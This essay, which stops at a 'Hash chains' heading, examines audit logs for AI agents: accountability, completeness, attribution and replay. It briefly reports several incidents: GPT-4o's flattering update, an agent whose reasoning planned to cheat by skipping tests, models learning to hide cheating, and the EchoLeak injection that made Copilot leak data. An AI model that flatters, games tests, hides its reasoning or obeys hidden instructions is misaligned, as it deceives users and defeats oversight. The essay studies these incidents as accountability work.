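# Audit Logs for AI Systems: Accountability, Privacy and Plausible Deniability

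## What an audit log is and what accountability requires

An audit log is a time-ordered record of events in a computer system, kept so that others can later check what happened. For an AI system, it covers what the system did, when, on whose instruction and with whose approval. Administrators of shared computers used such logs decades ago to trace break-ins and misuse. The logs matter more now because AI systems take actions as well as answer questions. An agent, a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with outside tools, can send an email, delete a file or pay out money, and someone may later have to account for those actions.

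A log, broadly, is any running record that a program writes, usually for the engineers who maintain it. One definition of *audit log* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "a chronological record of system activities", would fit almost any log. Another, a record "providing documentary evidence of specific events", is narrower and more useful here, because an audit log is evidence for a reader who did not run the system and may not trust the people who did. The EU's AI Act uses the broad sense when it requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)". Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the Act does not specify which records would settle any particular claim about a system.

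Live monitoring and documentation resemble audit logs but serve different purposes. Live monitoring examines events as they occur, so that someone can intervene. *Audit Trails*, a chapter of NIST's 1995 computer security handbook, treats it as one use of audit records, which staff can read either as the computer creates them or in a batch afterwards. But a monitor can block a bad payment without keeping any record of it. A log may still show who did what, even if nobody reads it until days later. Documentation, such as a model card, describes a model at one moment. A model card is a short document in which a developer sets out a model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls such documents snapshots. A reader can learn from one that a model is weak at arithmetic, but not what the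 model did on a particular day.

Finally, an explanation gives the reasons behind a decision. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes this from auditability, since an outsider can check a system against a standard even when nobody can explain its inner workings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, blurs this distinction slightly by asking developers of agents to log reasoning traces too, including plans that the agent rejected. These traces preserve the text the model produced before acting, but the log cannot establish whether that text gives the true cause of the action.

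### A refund, entry by entry

Take an invented case. An online marketplace uses an AI agent to handle complaints, under a rule that an employee must approve any refund above €200 before the money moves. On 12 May a customer reports a broken coffee grinder. The agent arranges a refund, and the marketplace deducts €480 from the seller's next payout. The seller insists that the grinder was intact when it left the workshop, and complains. The log holds five entries for the case:

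| Time | Account | Kind of entry | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | customer-5521 | Instruction | "The grinder came with a cracked housing. I want a refund." |
| 14:02:09 | agent-03, model version 4.2 | Tool call | Look up order 88310: €480, delivered 9 May |
| 14:02:15 | agent-03, model version 4.2 | Tool call, awaiting approval | Refund €480 on order 88310 to card ending 0417 |
| 14:06:51 | employee-17 | Human approval | Refund of €480 on order 88310 to card ending 0417 |
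| 14:06:52 | payment service | Result | Refund paid, reference R-9046 |

The timestamps show the order of events. Approval came one second before payment, so the marketplace followed its own rule. It came four and a half minutes after the request, so the employee at least had time to look at it. According to NIST's handbook, date and time can also help distinguish an impostor from the real user. For example, an approval at three in the morning from someone who works days would be worth checking.

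The account column shows which account was used, but not who was using it. A colleague at employee-17's unlocked computer would have produced the same log entry. The model version lets an investigator rerun the same complaint on the same model and look up the tests that version passed before release. The instruction shows whether the agent did what the customer wanted or went further. If the customer had asked for a replacement, the refund would have been the agent's own decision.

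A log entry for a tool call is of little use without the arguments, the values that the agent passed to the tool. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. Such a log covers the action, but an auditor can't recover the details from it. An entry that reads only "Refund tool called" would be nearly useless for the same reason. NIST made the same point about typed commands in 1995. An entry that records only "delete" could mean that a user was tidying up personal files or destroying evidence, and an auditor needs the name of the deleted file to tell which. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has adopted a draft that began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). According to Zhao, the draft's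 September 2026 version has the same gap, because its seven minimum fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient.

The approval entry needs to repeat the amount, the order and the card to show exactly what was approved. In a worked example by Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to an outside address after someone clicks a confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and that file. If the server's log is complete, this one email refutes the firm's statement. The click proves only that the chat window registered a confirmation under somebody's account. Even a proper approval doesn't record what the approver understood. Employee-17 may have studied a photograph of the crack or rushed through forty requests, and the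 entry at 14:06:51 would look the same.

An investigator can confirm from the result, but not from a request alone, that the money moved. The result also comes from the payment service, so the investigator does not have to rely on the agent's account.

Without the approval entry, the remaining four lines fit two explanations: nobody approved the refund, or somebody did and the entry went missing. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts when an auditor checks a record against a rule: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. They also prove that if a log's format has no place for a field that a rule depends on, no number of other entries will make compliance with that rule decidable. Even the full log can't settle the seller's actual complaint, because whether the grinder was intact when it left the workshop was never an event in the marketplace's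 computers.

### Event data and content

The five entries contain two kinds of information. Event data, such as the time, account, model version and tool, establishes that something happened. Content is what people or the system wrote or produced, such as the customer's message, an attached photograph or the agent's reply. This distinction predates AI. NIST's handbook prints a sample mail log that lists senders, recipients, message sizes and delivery status, but none of the messages' text. It also describes keystroke monitoring, which records everything a person types and the computer's responses.

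Commercial AI services make a similar distinction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives its enterprise customers an audit log that records the time, the person acting, the type of event, the object affected and the internet address. The log includes chat identifiers but not the chats' titles or text. The text is available through a separate export, which fewer people can access. The *Audit logs* page from Mistral, the French AI developer, lists similar fields. Its "actor" can be a person, an automated part of the system or an API key, the credential a program uses to sign in.

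The distinction is not clear-cut, though. The details Anthropic lists for the "conversation renamed" event include the conversation's new name, which may well reveal its subject. In the refund log, the tool call includes the amount and the card number, which an investigator needs but which are also information about someone's finances.

### Records from a system and records about it

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system from records about it. Every entry in the refund log is a record from a system, because it shows how the system actually ran. Records about a system cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include risk assessments, test data, staff manuals and sign-offs.

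An investigator often needs both. Suppose the marketplace had raised its approval limit from €200 to €500 a week earlier, so that the refund went through with no employee involved. The log of the refund would show no fault in the system. The seller would want to know who raised the limit, why, and whether anyone checked what the change would cost sellers.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a case of this sort, in which a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To review what happened, the bank's staff need to know which version of the model was live that day, which prompt templates and settings were in force, whether there were any emergency fixes, and who authorised each change. In many organisations, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping approvals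 and waivers in the same protected record as the technical events, so that staff can trace a model version to the person who released it.

A program can record the time of a refund automatically, but a person has to write down the reason for raising a limit, and may forget or prefer not to.

### What accountability requires

People often call an organisation "accountable" as praise, meaning that it seems open and fair. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call an actor to account. The second sense is the one that matters for logs, because one can check whether such an arrangement exists.

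Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a regulator, an employer or an affected individual. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as bad publicity or redress obtained by ombudsmen who cannot impose fines. Openness alone does not meet the definition, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum examining it. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but researchers on algorithmic systems, including Chappidi and colleagues, have adopted the model.

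In the refund example, the actor is the marketplace, or perhaps employee-17, but not the agent, which is neither a person nor an organisation. The seller complains to the marketplace without success and goes to court. At the first stage, when the marketplace has to give its account, the log is valuable because it records that the agent requested a refund, that someone approved it and that the payment went through. People still have to justify accepting a customer's word without a photograph and making the seller bear the loss, and the court can use the log to check the facts they state. The court's authority to question them, the contract law it applies and its power to order repayment all come from outside the log. If the marketplace's terms gave the seller no right to see the log and no one to appeal to, the marketplace would answer to nobody, even with a flawless log. NIST's handbook makes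 a more modest version of this point, that even the best audit trail is of limited value if nobody reviews it in time.

A forum can sometimes manage without a good log. Outsiders often cannot tell who inside an organisation contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation liable. The court can then order the marketplace to repay €480 without learning whether the model, the employee or the approval limit was at fault. Bovens prefers, on moral grounds, to judge each person by their own contribution, which is hard to do without detailed records.

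Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They define accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility from the evidence, which makes the claim almost true by definition. The claim is too strong under Bovens's definition, because an organisation can answer for an outcome even when nobody can reconstruct the internal steps that led to it.

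### The parties

Four parties recur in disputes over AI logs. The provider develops an AI system or offers it under its own name. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a company that offers a system under its own name is a provider even if someone else developed the system and even if the company charges nothing. In the refund case, the provider is the company behind model version 4.2. The deployer, here the marketplace, uses the system in its own work. The user gives the system instructions or works with it directly, as the customer does on one side of the refund case and employee-17 does on the other. The person affected bears the consequences and may never have used the system. Here that is the seller, who lost €480 but took no part in the exchange.

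Access to the evidence is very uneven. The marketplace holds the log, the provider holds most of the records about the model, and the seller has a payout statement showing a deduction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a different view of the record for each role. Auditors would see policy versions, the scope of permissions and any overrides. An affected person would see only the action that concerned them, its claimed basis, the provider responsible and the available remedy.

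This division is needed because the log that could settle the seller's complaint also contains the customer's words, part of a card number and a minute-by-minute record of an employee's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google's warning that logs become targets for attackers because they can contain sensitive inputs. Keeping less would spare these people some exposure, but employee-17 could then deny having approved the refund, and the marketplace could blame the model, with no record to contradict either of them.

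## The argument that complete logs make AI systems accountable

The usual case for audit logs starts from denials of this kind. If the log is complete, the argument runs, nobody can plausibly dispute what the AI system did or who allowed it, so somebody will have to answer for it. Getting from the log to the answer takes five premises:

1. Coverage: every consequential act leaves an entry.
2. Attribution: a reader can tie each entry to a responsible person or organisation.
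3. Integrity: the entries survive unaltered until someone asks for them.
4. Access: a forum can obtain the entries and understand them.
5. Consequences: the forum can impose something on the actor it judges.

The argument fails if any one of these points fails. Coverage and integrity depend mainly on engineering. Most objections to the argument concern the other three, which also depend on institutions.

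### Why AI strengthens the case

The same premises would apply to a payroll program, but an auditor who doubts one can usually run it again on the same inputs and get the same payslip. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a second run shows what the model tends to do, which may differ from what it did on 12 May. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) concludes that an organisation needs to keep the inputs, the exchanges with outside tools, the check that the output had to pass and the decision to accept it, but doesn't need to repeat the model's run word for word.

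The model may also have changed in the meantime. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Anyone who tried to reproduce one of its answers on another version would have been testing a different model.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that an agent may take several consequential actions before a human notices, and may start further agents to do parts of the job. There would then be no human witness to question afterwards. Other harms build up too slowly to notice. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens CVs, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and then analyses how they perform. A bias in its choices could become entrenched over the years, and the worst effects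 might be visible only to someone who compared many companies. Most employers could not ask their staff to keep a detailed record of their own work, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to do so automatically.

The number of organisations involved also makes the problem of many hands worse. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this problem among public officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. An AI system is often the work of several companies. One trains the model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower job), a third hosts it and a fourth offers it to customers. Ojewale and colleagues note that failures tend to emerge where one company's work meets another's, so each company can say, perhaps truthfully, that its own part worked.

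### What the records should cover

Accountability depends on records about a system as well as the logs it produces. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) describes traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Organisations tend to record how a system works better than they record its purpose. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), software tools keep version histories automatically, but teams record changes of goals in ad hoc documents at best. The exceptions are heavily regulated fields such as medical devices and flight control.

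In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a related idea, reviewability, which they take from English administrative law, the law by which courts supervise public bodies. Judges in these cases generally examine how an official made a decision rather than whether it was right. They ask whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided even the appearance of bias, and made the decision personally instead of delegating it.

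Cobbe and colleagues extend this approach to automated decisions in companies as well as government. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask at each stage who might have to account to whom. The records should be relevant to that account, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to their readers.

This demands less than recording everything, and it leaves the format open. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tries to settle the format for one class of decisions. It requires that a reader be able to understand the decision from a single record made when the organisation issued the decision.

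### The bank's mortgage chatbot

Ojewale and colleagues offer a more detailed design for language models. Small pieces of software attached to the training, deployment and monitoring tools write an entry whenever something changes. Staff enter approvals, waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control) and attestations (statements about, for example, the licence for a dataset). Each entry includes identifiers for the model, dataset or deployment, so an auditor can collect all the entries about one chatbot.

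The unsuitable mortgage at their imaginary bank is a good test of what such a record can settle. The bank buys a model from a provider, fine-tunes it on old customer-service transcripts and its mortgage policies, and releases it to some of its web and mobile customers. When the customer complains months later, the bank's reviewers might ask:

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which version was this customer using? | Deployment and rollout entries, with dates and customer groups |
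| What had the bank trained it on, and how did it do in tests? | Fine-tuning and evaluation entries, with the versions of the data and code |
| Which instructions and settings were in force? | Configuration entries, including prompt templates and the link to the product catalogue |
| Who allowed the release, and on what conditions? | Approvals and waivers, with stated reasons |
| What exactly did the chatbot advise? | A separate log of conversations, if the bank kept one |
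| Why did it give that advice? | No single record |

The answers about versions, settings and approvals could greatly change who is to blame. If the bank approved a small pilot and someone then widened the release without permission, that person should explain why. If an engineer changed the prompt template after the last evaluation, the customer used a version of the chatbot that nobody had tested. If every change was approved but the tests never included an applicant with a low income, the reviewers should question whoever signed off the tests.

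The record is weakest on the conversation itself. Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to try out their design, and its entry for each exchange holds a hash of the request and the reply, with an optional short preview. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but a reader can't recover the words from it. They suggest linking these entries to a fuller log with stricter access. Without that log, the bank could prove which model was live and who approved it but still not know what the model told the customer.

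The library shows that developers can produce such entries with few changes to common tools. It doesn't show that investigators reach better conclusions with them, and Ojewale and colleagues leave how auditors use such records to future research.

### From an entry to a responsible party

Attribution is fairly easy inside a single bank, where staff sign in to their own accounts. It is harder when one company's agent acts on another company's website. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, labels on an agent's requests that link an action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. If someone reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on its transactions to find the deployer and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

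Under a NIST design principle quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), it should be possible to trace security-relevant actions to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". Identifiers for AI systems would not always make this possible. In 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had created another agent. A user who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware also bypasses the deployer who would have attached the identifier.

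A log can correctly name the person who approved an action and still lead people to blame the wrong person. In slides hosted by the Italian research foundation FUB (2020), Kroll cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people whose only role in an automated system is to take the blame when it fails. If the marketplace expects employee-17 to get through forty refunds an hour, that employee may be one of them. The approval entry makes it easy to blame the employee, although whoever set the quota had more control over the outcome.

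The best reply is that logs can also record the conditions in which people give their approval. In another scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, an assistant drafts visit notes for doctors, who must check every draft. Some patients with abnormal test results then get their follow-up late. The investigators want to know which version of the assistant each doctor used and how often doctors accepted its drafts with hardly any edits. If nearly all the doctors did this, the health system was relying on a safeguard that didn't exist, and investigators would miss that problem if they only blamed the doctor in one case.

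Good records also help clear people who are wrongly accused. Suppose the €480 had gone to a stranger's card and the marketplace accused employee-17 of approving it. The entry at 14:06:51 includes the card number that the employee approved, which could clear them. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an incomplete record may suggest that the problem lies in the wrong place, so poor records can instead cast suspicion on innocent people. Completeness is especially important to people who did nothing. One entry may be enough to incriminate someone, but a person can use the log to show that they never approved a refund only if it records every approval.

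### What happened, but not why

None of this explains why the chatbot recommended the wrong mortgage, which is arguably what the customer most wants to know. Ojewale and colleagues accept that their records establish the order of events but don't show that one event caused another. To find the cause, the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff.

But the forum often doesn't need an explanation of how the model works. English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that courts could mostly review a public body's automated decisions without that explanation. The same approach would work for the bank. If the chatbot never received the customer's income, a record of its inputs would show this, and the bank would have to justify letting the chatbot recommend mortgages without that information.

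Logs also help investigators choose between explanations of an incident. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into the system's design, its circumstances, and errors in how the agent handled the task, and they identify the records that could test each one. One of their cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories leave at least two explanations open. The model may have treated the hidden text as a request from the user, or it may have detected a malicious command and complied anyway. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text and its outputs to determine which happened.

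An even better test is to replay the events with one thing changed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) sets out levels of record-keeping for this purpose. Most monitoring tools already keep enough for an auditor to put an agent's steps in order. With fuller records, the auditor could rerun one step with a different action while keeping the random choices in the rest of the run the same. In the refund case, the rerun could have the agent ask for a photograph of the grinder before requesting the refund. If the refund no longer followed, the missing check made a difference. However, few organisations have any duty to keep the logs this reply depends on. The paper finds that no provision of the EU AI Act requires records of this quality, and that the logs providers keep under the Act today are insufficient even for putting the steps in order.

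Complete records also don't guarantee that investigators can explain a failure. OpenAI had full access to its own systems when it investigated GPT-4o's flattery, but it wrote only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part in tipping the scales", as Ezell and colleagues recount.

A model's written reasoning can reveal a lot about why it acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning text contained its plan to cheat by skipping the tests. But they also cite evidence that the text is not always faithful to the process that produces the model's actions. Training can make it less faithful. Researchers found that when developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, it may learn to hide the behaviour.

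The text is still worth keeping as a lead for investigators to check against the tool calls and results. If an agent writes that it plans to skip the tests and then skips them, that is strong evidence. Innocent-looking text is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Investigators can sometimes also test the text by replay. If the refund agent wrote that it was paying because the housing was cracked, an auditor can delete the mention of the crack from the complaint and see whether the agent still pays.

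### More entries than anyone can read

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that continuous use of a model can generate millions of records, and *Governing AI Agents* cites a warning that agents may produce thousands of words of reasoning per action. A forum that receives all of this may be no better informed than before. Cobbe and colleagues borrow two terms for this problem from Stohl and colleagues. Strategic opacity means deliberately obscuring the facts with too much information or badly presented information. Inadvertent opacity has the same effect, but it happens because nobody considered what the reader would need.

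Cobbe and colleagues take the beginnings of a reply from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who want to hold systems accountable by "looking across them" instead of inside them. On this view, a court needs a connected account of how people and software together produced the outcome. The bank's reviewers could start with the chain of approvals and turn to the chatbot's detailed logs only where they had questions about that chain.

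The volume of logs is less of an obstacle when somebody has complained. The bank's reviewers know the customer, the date and the chatbot, and with shared identifiers they can narrow millions of entries to a manageable number. When nobody has complained, as with the biased hiring agent, volume is a serious obstacle because an overseer has to look for a pattern without knowing which one. The overseer will need software to summarise the records and flag anomalies, and that software can also make mistakes.

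A log is complete if it has an entry for every event of the kinds that matter, so it does not have to record everything. Somebody has to decide in advance which kinds those are, and may guess wrong.

### Who can ask, and what follows

In practice, the argument is weakest on access. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, report that few organisations give independent researchers access for evaluations, whereas regulated audit authorities in finance have a right to the information. Companies do audit themselves, but Verma and colleagues find that they rarely share the results with outsiders, who don't regard such audits as credible or independent. The EU AI Act requires an independent body to assess some high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, but this assessment takes place before deployment, so it can't settle a later dispute over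 what a system did to a particular person.

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of whether an algorithm disadvantages a group of people, such as non-white defendants seeking parole, and varied how complete and detailed the auditor's data were. Auditors with incomplete data were more likely to underestimate the disparities, and synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, tended to hide them. An organisation that hands over an incomplete log may therefore look fairer than it is.

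A forum with full access must still be able to interpret the logs. Ezell and colleagues worry that investigations of confidential data will remain restricted to regulators and similar bodies, which may lack the necessary technical expertise. Developers have the expertise and the logs but little incentive to share unwelcome findings. Civil-society databases of AI incidents are open to everyone, but they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions and contain no activity logs.

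Kroll (2020) argues in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that transparency is useful only insofar as it serves accountability. Even if a regulator obtains the bank's log and understands it, the customer still has an unsuitable mortgage unless they can sue, complain to an ombudsman or get the regulator to act.

This defeats the claim that logging alone makes an AI system accountable, but it doesn't make logging pointless. A lawsuit or a new law may create a forum years after the event, and that forum can't recreate entries that nobody kept. Existing forums also depend on the records organisations keep. A draft of the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, asked providers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". A provider with poor logs could comply by reporting very little. Logs may also deter misconduct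 before any forum gets involved, though that needs separate evidence.

### Logging a developer's own use of AI

These problems are worst when a developer uses its most capable systems itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such use can be extensive. The paper cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

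Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards than public ones. Some are "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request, and some can change experimental code or launch training runs. An employee with the right permissions could make such a system cause harm, deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

When a public chatbot misbehaves, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so people can discover the failure even without a log. When a developer uses a system internally, the public can't observe it, and the developer's own records, and employees willing to talk about them, may be the only evidence. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about banks and cloud companies that build agents for their own use, because so many people depend on their services. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend the argument to governments.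 They worry that a small group in control of very powerful AI could use it to seize power, and that few outsiders would notice beforehand.

A private log of a company's private conduct may have a forum inside the company, despite the objection that it has none. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says greater transparency should help outside overseers and also assure board members and safety teams about how their own company uses AI. A board can question managers and replace them if it learns what to ask about.

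The law gives overseers outside the company only limited access to information. Kwon and Casper compared the rules as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI systems, both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of it. However, the developer writes the summaries, and neither law requires the underlying evaluation data or provides for independent verification. A proposed federal law would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because regulators need information to begin overseeing a company but could compel the company to provide it only through that oversight.

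In nuclear power, by contrast, the US regulator stations inspectors at facilities, where they have real-time access to monitoring data and don't have to wait for the operator's summary. An overseer of internal AI use would be better placed with the developer's full log than with a quarterly summary, but would still be relying on a record that the developer had written and stored, and could have edited.

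## What makes a log complete and hard to alter

An organisation that keeps its own log can make it unreliable as evidence by failing to record an event or by changing entries afterwards. Cryptography gives easy protection against later changes but almost none against omitted events, so completeness needs separate checks.

### Four tests of completeness

An auditor with a list of the kinds of events that matter can test whether a log is complete by checking which kinds it covers, how much of each event it records, whether every entry has an author, and whether any periods are missing.

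A log can easily miss actions that were not taken. A marketplace may log every refund its agent pays but none that it refuses, so a customer who complains about a refusal would find no record of it. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines events to include even "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur". Under that definition, the log also needs an entry when nobody answers a request for approval.

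A log entry can also omit the part that matters. Some software truncates long texts to save space. If an agent reads a forty-page contract and the log keeps only the first two pages, the clause that misled the agent may be missing from the log.

Logs tend not to identify who took an action when agents share an account. If a company runs twelve agents under a single login, its log may record every action without showing which agent took it or for whom.

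When a log has no entries for a period, it can be hard to tell whether nothing happened or the logger failed. To show that it is still running, the logger can write an entry every minute or so, called a heartbeat. It can also number the entries, so that a jump from 611 to 640 reveals that some are missing. Storage can also fill up, and someone has to decide beforehand whether the agent should then stop or continue without a record. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles such failures.

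The same draft recommends that entries follow the order of events where this is technically feasible. This is harder when the timestamps come from several companies' clocks. In the €480 refund, the employee's approval is timestamped one second before the payment service's report of the payment. If the marketplace's clock ran two seconds slow, the employee actually approved the refund after the payment, and the marketplace broke its own rule.

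### Reconstructing an agent's run

For an AI agent, the practical goal is a log from which an outsider can reconstruct a run, meaning everything the agent did on one job. The model's name and its final answer are far from enough. Ojewale and colleagues would give version numbers to prompts, search indexes, tool descriptions and safety policies, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. A fairly full list looks like this:

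| What the log holds | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whose servers ran it | Which model to test |
| Generation settings, such as the length limit and the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are | Whether an odd answer was a rare draw or a typical one |
| Versions of the prompts, tool descriptions, search indexes and safety policies | What instructions and limits the agent had |
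| Everything the model received at each step, in order, including retrieved documents and notes from earlier conversations | What information the model had when it acted |
| The model's output at each step | What it asked for before other software changed or blocked the request |
| Each tool call with its arguments and the full reply | Whether the agent misread a correct reply or received a wrong one |
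| Errors, retries and fallbacks | Why one request had two effects |
| Approvals, refusals and interruptions by people | Whether anyone had a chance to stop it |
| A shared identifier for the run and for any further agents it started | Which entries belong to the same job |

A complete log records retries and what caused them. Suppose the payment service pays out the €480, but its confirmation gets lost on the network. The agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, and the customer receives €960. Without an entry for the lost confirmation, an investigator might conclude that the agent had decided to pay double.

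With all these entries, the investigator can read what happened. Rerunning the agent may produce a different result, even with the same model and inputs, because the software normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities the language model computes. If the log includes the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, a rerun can repeat them. But commercial services don't always let customers set a seed.

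A temperature of zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, doesn't fully solve this. Computers round off as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A busy server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

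The data the agent looks up also changes. Order 88310 now shows a refund, so an agent that looked it up again would get a different reply. An investigator who reruns the agent should give it the saved replies instead of access to the live tools, which also prevents a second €480 refund to the customer.

### What a missing entry proves

A missing entry is stronger evidence that an event didn't happen if the log usually records most such events. Suppose a company suspects that an employee used an AI agent to open a confidential salary file. Investigators think it as likely as not that the employee did, then check the log and find no entry for it.

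A suspicion of 50% means that in 200 such cases, we would expect 100 employees to have opened the file and 100 not to have. If the log records 99% of file reads, one of the employees who opened the file will have no entry, along with the 100 who didn't open it. So only one of the 101 employees without an entry opened the file, and the suspicion falls from 50% to about 1%. If the log records only 80% of file reads, 20 of the 120 employees without an entry opened the file, and the suspicion falls only to about 17%.

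The general rule is short. If a log catches a share c of the events, and never records one that didn't happen, then a missing entry multiplies the odds of guilt by 1 − c. The result also depends on the other evidence. If the employee had quoted a colleague's exact salary at lunch, the investigators might have started at 90%, or odds of nine to one:

| Share of file reads the log catches | Suspicion after a missing entry, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
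|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 8% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |

The missing entry in the 99% log is strong evidence that an employee is innocent, even after that lunch, but with the 80% log they remain the likely culprit. The company also needs a complete log to stop suspecting innocent staff and to catch the guilty ones, a fifth of whom leave no trace in the 80% log.

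A missing entry can also count against the organisation that keeps the log. Suppose the refund log had no approval entry, and the marketplace told the seller that employee-17 approved the €480 refund but the entry went missing. A court should be sceptical of this excuse if the log loses one approval in a hundred, but could believe it if the log loses one in five. An organisation that expects to make such excuses therefore has a reason to tolerate a log that loses entries.

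These figures assume that the log misses events at random. Someone who knows which kinds of access the log misses will use those, so the 99% average doesn't apply to them. Failures also come in clusters. If the 80% log missed each read independently, three suspected reads with no entries would cut a 50% suspicion to under 1%. But if the logger was down all afternoon, investigators learn no more from three missing entries than from one.

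The company also needs evidence for the 99% figure. It could have a test account open 300 files, then check that the log has 300 matching entries. If the log missed at least 1% of reads, it would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The test would cover only the ways of opening a file that the testers had thought of, so it helps to also compare the log with a record kept by someone else. For example, the marketplace could check its refund entries against the payment service's monthly statement.

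### What developers log in practice

There is little published evidence on what share of events real AI logs record. In 2025 a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot left some file access out of audit logs, and Microsoft fixed it without notifying customers, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025).

Better evidence exists on which kinds of information developers choose to log. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub whose code or discussions showed some concern for responsible AI. They examined how these projects used 20 software libraries for privacy, fairness, explainability and security, then compared what the projects logged with what an auditor would want.

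The projects commonly logged performance, such as the size of a model's prediction errors during training. They did not commonly log measures of responsible behaviour, such as whether a model treats groups of people equally, how much its results could reveal about any one person in the training data, or how much each input contributed to a prediction. An auditor who later asked whether a hiring model had favoured men would have to work it out from the data, if the data still existed.

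The imbalance starts before logging, since 5,120 of the 5,733 calls to the 20 libraries concerned privacy and only 118 (2.1%) concerned fairness. In a sample of 382 discussions of bugs and feature requests, Foalem and colleagues found 31 that touched on any responsible-AI principle. The call counts are a rough guide to priorities, because one project can call a privacy function hundreds of times in a loop or a test.

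The sample favoured projects whose developers were interested in the subject, so typical projects may well log less. But public code on GitHub includes experiments and coursework, and a bank's private system could be much better. The study also proposes a list of what developers should log. Practitioners who answered a survey supported the list, but only 22 did so, 0.8% of those invited. The missing measures are mostly records about a model, so the study doesn't establish how often a working agent's log omits a file read or a payment.

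### Hash chains

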